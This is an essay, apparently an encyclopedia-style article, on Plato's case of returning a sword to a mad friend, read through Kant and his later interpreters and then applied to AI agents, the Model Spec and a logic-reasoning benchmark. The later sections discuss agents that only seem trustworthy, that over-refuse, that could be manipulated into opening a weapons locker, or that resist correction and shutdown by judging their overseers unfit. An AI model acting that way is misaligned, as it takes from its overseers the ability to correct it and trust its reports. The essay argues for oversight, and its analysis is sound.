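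The story is possible, but the truth is much more likely to lead the murderer to his victim. And the truthful man escapes blame only if he had no choice but to tell the truth, which Constant denied. Still, the argument does give the keeper a reason to be careful about lying. If he falsely tells his mad friend that the blacksmith has the sword, and the friend attacks the blacksmith, the keeper will bear some responsibility. Refusing openly would not have put the blacksmith in danger.

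Kant also attacks exceptions in general. Constant had suggested that when a true principle seems impossible to apply, we are missing a "middle principle" that connects it with the case. Kant agrees that such principles can define more closely how to apply a rule, but says they can never contain exceptions, because exceptions would destroy the rule's universality. He thinks a man who is asked whether he intends to speak the truth, and who wants time to consider possible exceptions, is already a potential liar. Aquinas, by contrast, expected the rule about returning deposits to fail in a few cases and relied on the keeper to recognise them.

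Kant's strictness is less of a problem for the keeper than for the householder, who gives his friend away by saying yes. The keeper can admit that he has the sword and leave it locked in a chest, since a duty to answer truthfully is not a duty to hand anything over. Telling the truth conflicts with keeping the sword from the madman only if the madman can break the chest open. If he can, and he forces the keeper to say whether the sword is inside, Kant's rule still requires a truthful yes.

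### Would Kant return the sword?

Neither Kant's 1797 essay nor his best-known example of a deposit includes a mad owner or a weapon. Commentators make the link with Plato. Timmermann, for instance, says that Plato's case is not about lying, because the keeper made his promise in good faith. But he thinks it has the same structure as Constant's, since both raise the question of whether we must meet a strict obligation when doing so is likely to cause great harm.

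In section 4 of the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant tests a maxim, the principle on which a person acts, by asking whether everyone could act on it. In his example, a man whose maxim is to increase his wealth by every safe means holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. Kant asks whether it could be a law that everyone may deny having received a deposit when nobody can prove that he did. He answers that such a law would destroy itself, because there would no longer be any deposits.

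Hegel later objected that a world without deposits contains no contradiction. That is true, but the man's plan depends on deposits. He wants to profit from people's trust in keepers, and if everyone acted as he does, nobody would trust a keeper with anything.

The maxim "keep a weapon from a deranged owner until he recovers" passes the same test. If every keeper followed it and everyone knew this, people would still deposit their weapons, because a sane owner would get his back on request and a deranged one would get his back once he recovered. Some owners would prefer such a keeper. The keeper's purpose is to prevent bloodshed, and he could achieve it just as well if every other keeper did the same.

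Kant's first test doesn't show that the keeper must withhold the sword, because deposits would also still exist if keepers returned weapons to everyone, sane or not. If a maxim passes that test, Kant then asks whether the agent could will a world in which everyone acted on it. The keeper might go mad himself one day, and he could hardly want other people to arm him then, so he has a reason not to arm his friend.

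The result depends on how one words the maxim. "Keep a deposit whenever I think the owner might do harm with it" is riskier, since any nervous keeper could then withhold an owner's property, and many owners might prefer to hide their valuables themselves. "Keep a deposit whenever I can get away with calling the owner mad" fails for the same reason as the embezzler's maxim in Kant. A dishonest keeper can always describe his conduct in the respectable words of the first maxim. Kant would reply that the test applies to the principle the keeper really acts on, and that a keeper who would have returned a worthless sword but holds on to a valuable one is not acting to prevent bloodshed. This helps a keeper who is honest with himself, but the owner still can't see which maxim the keeper is following.

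The maxim about the weapon also has a condition, that the owner is mad, and it passes the test with that condition. It is therefore hard to see why "lie to a murderer to save his victim" should not pass too.

### Kant's later defenders

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Right to Lie: Kant on Dealing with Evil* (1986), argues that lying to a murderer who comes to the house passes Kant's test. The murderer normally hides his purpose and assumes the householder doesn't know it. Even if everyone lied to murderers, he would expect a truthful answer, because he doesn't think he has been recognised as one. The lie passes the test because it would still work if everyone told it.

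Timmermann objects to making permission to lie depend on the murderer's deceit. The murderer in the older versions comes with his sword drawn and deceives nobody, and it would be odd if we were allowed to lie to a sly murderer but not to an honest one. Korsgaard saw this difficulty and accepted that the argument from deceit does not cover a murderer who announces what he is going to do.

Her argument may apply better to Plato's friend. He shouts for his sword and hides nothing, but he probably doesn't know he is mad. If everyone lied to the mad, he would still believe the keeper, because he wouldn't think the practice applied to him. An owner who knows about his fits, and has perhaps been told of earlier lies, would be harder to deceive.

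Korsgaard finds a stricter standard in Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. Nobody can agree to a deception he doesn't know is happening, so this principle forbids lying even to the murderer. She concludes that Kant's theory needs two levels. The stricter principle describes how people should live with one another, but when following it would make us tools of evil, we may fall back on the test of universal law. The mad friend does not fit easily into this scheme. He is dangerous without being evil, and it seems harsh to withdraw the higher standard from a man because he is ill. But he might agree to the lie beforehand, while sane, and thank the keeper for it afterwards.

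Helga Varden, in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door... One More Time* (2010), takes Kant's essay to be about law. In Kant's legal philosophy, a private person who lies to a murderer does not violate the murderer's rights, though he becomes responsible for any bad consequences. The wrong to mankind in general is legally punishable only when somebody lies to a public authority or as its representative. Varden also discusses the case most modern readers think of, a family hiding Jews from the Nazis. She argues that the Nazis did not count as a public authority on Kant's view, so the family had no legal duty to tell them the truth. Whether lying is a vice is a separate question for ethics.

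This makes the essay much easier to accept, but it requires reading the essay in light of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant's book on legal philosophy from the same year. Timmermann thinks that the two works conflict, and that the essay asserts an unconditional legal duty to be truthful. He adds that moving from ethics to law would not rescue Kant, since by the 1790s Kant was just as strict in ethics, where he treated any untruthful declaration as a way of degrading oneself. Timmermann also rejects attempts to explain the strictness away, such as Allen Wood's suggestion that Kant exaggerated for the good of his audience, because that would mean Kant lied to his audience about lying.

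On Varden's reading, the keeper has to be more careful than the householder about which lie he tells. In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant's example of a falsehood that violates someone's rights is a false claim about a contract, made to deprive a person of what is his. The householder's lie takes nothing from the murderer. But a keeper who tells his friend "you never gave me a sword" denies the deposit, and if the friend believes him, or dies before recovering his sanity, his family may never get the sword back. Saying "the blacksmith has it" leaves the friend's claim to the sword intact, though it may put the blacksmith in danger.

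## Fixed rules and judgement in artificial agents

Plato's keeper can recognise a raving friend without being told what madness looks like. Engineers can't assume that a software agent, a program that acts on people's instructions, will do the same, and some researchers have used Plato's example to explain why. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, retell it with a borrowed knife. The friend comes to your door, hysterical, and demands the knife so that he can kill a man who has upset him. Plato's friend announces no such plan. The change makes the answer easier because you no longer have to judge the friend's state of mind, since even a sane man who said this shouldn't get the knife.

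Badea and Artus take the story as an early sign of what they call the interpretation problem, which is that people or machines can interpret any rule in endlessly many ways, including valid ones that we would dislike. They base this on the idea, from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. If you add a second rule to explain how to apply the first, the second needs interpreting too, and so on without end. They think the danger grows with a machine's power to affect the world. A program that only plays chess, for example, can invent strange strategies without hurting anyone.

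Badea and Artus's best example comes from American football. Players once linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. Nothing in the rules forbade this "flying wedge", but it was dangerous and boring to watch, so the sport banned it. The rules had never mentioned skill or flair, and people may not have noticed how much they valued these qualities until the wedge began to drive them out. Badea and Artus conclude that the values we use to apply and amend rules lie outside the rules.

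### A clear rule with a wrong answer

Plato's case doesn't quite fit this account. The rule "give back what you have received" is clear, but the keeper would do wrong by obeying it. "Do no harm" is less clear, since people can honestly disagree about whether a painful truth counts as harm. A sharper definition of harm might settle that disagreement, but defining the terms of the keeper's rule more sharply would not make it right to obey.

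Badea and Artus use "interpretation" broadly enough to cover both difficulties. The football players defeated the purpose of the rules while following them to the letter, and they didn't misread any of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine does the same with its instructions when it pursues its goal of collecting as many paperclips as possible until it uses its makers' atoms as raw material. The keeper would also follow the letter of his instructions and defeat their purpose if he returned the weapons.

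But the rules allowed many other tactics, so a team that cared about the spirit of the game could avoid the wedge without breaking any rule. The keeper can respect the purpose of his rule only by breaking it, or by supposing that it was never meant for madmen, as Augustine did with the promise about the sword. An agent that has learned to choose well among the actions its instructions permit may still not know when to disobey an instruction.

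### Whether values escape the regress

Badea and Artus propose to build agents around values, such as honesty or respect for property, and to rank moral goals above practical ones. The designers would judge the agent by the character it shows. Words and code can't convey a value exactly, so Badea and Artus recommend "show, not tell", in which the designers let the agent act, examine its reasons, correct it and try again.

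A value written into a program is as open to interpretation as a rule. Property counts in favour of returning the knife and safety counts against it, so the agent needs to know which matters more. "Safety before property" is itself a rule, and an agent that applied it strictly would never return a kitchen knife to anyone. Badea and Artus admit that programming has to start from symbols of some kind. They welcome the vagueness of values because it leaves the agent room to improvise, but it would also let a badly trained agent keep the gold.

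Badea and Artus also suggest "relational" values. The agent would aim to be trusted by particular people rather than to be honest in the abstract, and its designers could measure that trust by asking those people. This works poorly with the friend at the door, who will trust a keeper who hands over the knife and feel betrayed by one who refuses. The friend may change his mind next week, and the man he wanted to kill will certainly disagree with him, so the designers have to decide whose trust counts, and when. The agent might also learn only to seem trustworthy. Badea and Artus cite the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a machine that tries to make people happy by paralysing their faces into smiles.

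Still, people do stop the regress. Cephalus agreed about the mad friend at once, without consulting a further rule, and Aristotle would have said he learned to do so through long experience. This is the best argument for "show, not tell". But a machine may not learn the same lesson from the same examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains how the maker of ChatGPT sets out the behaviour it wants, warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. An agent trained on a hundred raving owners might have learned to refuse anybody who shouts, including a watchman shouting for his sword because raiders are coming.

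### The weapon as a logic problem

In July 2026 Plato's weapon turned up in research on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning*, use it to illustrate a method for getting such models to reason more reliably. The model has to decide whether the statement "All acts of repaying debts are just" is correct, given these premises:

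1. Returning borrowed money is a repayment that restores rightful property and endangers no innocent people. Any such action is just.
2. Returning a borrowed weapon is also a repayment. If the owner has become mentally unstable, returning it enables harm to innocent people.
3. Any action that enables harm to innocent people is not just.

Before the model reasons, the method lists six claims: all repayments are just, none are, some are, some are not, they are either all just or all unjust, and they are mixed. The money example shows that some repayments are just, and the weapon example shows that some are not. So repayments are mixed, which rules out "all" and "none", and the model answers "False". The weapon example alone would have refuted the statement, but the extra claims guard against concluding from it that repaying debts is never just.

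The logic is correct, but the premises already state that returning the weapon enables harm and that enabling harm is unjust. The model therefore skips the difficult step of recognising the exception, which Cephalus had to do himself. A working agent would have to notice that an ordinary request for the return of property had become dangerous, perhaps without anyone mentioning danger.

The translation into logical symbols also drops the weapon from the second premise, which in English is about returning a weapon to an unstable owner. Under the resulting formula, any action whose owner is mentally unstable enables harm to innocent people, so it would be unjust to give a cold madman his cloak back. The error doesn't change the answer here, but it would matter to an agent that had to act on the formula.

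Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five sets of problems. One of them, RepublicQA, comes from *Semantic-Aware Logical Reasoning via a Semiotic Framework*, an earlier paper by much the same group (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They drew the statements and premises by hand from classical writing on justice, morality, agency and knowledge, and two graduate students annotated them. The model must classify each statement as true, false or uncertain. The new method scored 81.5, 86.5 and 78.5 per cent on RepublicQA with three different models, beating the next best method, the group's own earlier one, by 2, 4 and 2 points.

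These gains are small. The 2025 paper lists 600 problems, but every score on RepublicQA is a whole or half percentage, which suggests that the group tested only 200. If so, a gain of two points is four more correct answers. Removing the natural-language part of the method and relying on the formulas had a much larger effect. With DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy on RepublicQA fell from 81.5 to 40 per cent, not much better than guessing among three answers. The English evidently contained much of the information the model needed, including details like the weapon.

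### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's March 2026 account of the Spec doesn't mention Plato, but the company faces the problem he raised. Users and outside developers can override the Spec's defaults but not its hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, for instance on helping with catastrophic or direct physical harm. Under the Spec, a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without lecturing the user, but it should refuse to help make a bomb. The hard rules would presumably also forbid helping the friend who wants his knife so that he can kill someone.

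OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organise the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who compared the two versions, reports that the red lines are unchanged and that the order of authority is fundamentally the same.

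Mowshowitz quotes passages that warn against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases that people did not fully anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgement with its own. In the Spec's example, a user is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that he might regret it, but should not treat its guess about his regret as a decision he has already made.

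One idea is that a keeper may act on what his mad friend would say once he recovered. In the email case, the Spec lets the model raise such a thought but not act on it. The sword case is different if the friend means to kill, because other people's lives are at stake. The email case gives less guidance about Xenophon's depressed friend, who was a danger only to himself. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One could say the same of Plato's example, since nobody in the dialogue hesitates over it.

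Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on character. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec, which still consists of principles and rules of action, with Claude's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. Anthropic's approach is closer to what Badea and Artus recommend, and it raises the same question of whether the character an agent shows in training will persist when it meets an unfamiliar owner.

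### The case for firm rules

In March, OpenAI argued that written rules will remain useful even when models become much more capable. People can tell from a published rule whether a surprising answer is a fault or intended, and they can argue about the rule and get it changed. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide for itself where the limits are. Plato's keeper had known his friend when he was sane, but a model rarely knows a user's full situation and may have only a few lines of text from a stranger.

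A firm rule does not guarantee predictable behaviour. OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. But people can still check an agent's behaviour against the rule.

A firm rule also makes an agent harder to manipulate. Suppose an agent guards a weapons locker and may open it for any owner who seems sane and has a good reason. A murderer then needs only to stay calm and say that raiders are at the wall. A thief could get the real owner locked out by telling the agent that the owner has gone mad. The revised Spec lists manipulation by third parties among the main sources of risk. If the agent opens the locker only when two named people ask together, neither story will work. The rule will sometimes keep out an honest watchman, which may be acceptable for a weapons locker but would hardly be acceptable for a medicine cabinet.

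The most serious objection to giving an agent the keeper's discretion is that the agent might use it to resist its owners' control. Owners need to be able to correct an agent or switch it off, and an agent that withheld things whenever it thought its owner unfit might refuse to allow this too. Its refusal might occasionally prevent a disaster if its judgement were sound, but an agent with faulty judgement might think the people trying to repair it were mad and stop them from fixing the fault. The owners could not easily tell which kind of agent they had, because both would say that they were refusing for everyone's good.

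OpenAI has added a section on human oversight to its Model Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that models should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. According to Mowshowitz, they should also tell people when they disagree with a decision. An agent can follow all of these rules while openly refusing to give the friend the knife, as long as it lets its owner switch it off.

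This arrangement fails if the dangerous person can retrain the agent, since he can train it to give him the knife. An ordinary user of ChatGPT can't do this, because OpenAI writes the Spec and trains the models. The question of who decides that the owner is mad therefore also applies to the company and whoever supervises it. A rule that the agent must always accept correction doesn't settle that question, but it does keep the agent from settling it alone.

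Until people know how far they can trust an agent's judgement, they can limit its power. Badea and Artus suggest giving a machine only as much power as its reasoning can handle, and mention the view that a moral adviser is the most powerful kind of machine that is safe to start with. An adviser could warn the keeper that his friend looks dangerous, but the keeper would still hold the key. For agents that do act, OpenAI's guidance on side effects favours reversible steps, which would usually mean keeping a weapon overnight when in doubt. In October the company turned this guidance into a principle that users can explicitly override. The blogger Mowshowitz regretted the change, although an AI model he consulted assessed it as making no practical difference. A user in a rage could now tell the agent to disregard side effects, but the hard limits on physical harm would still apply.
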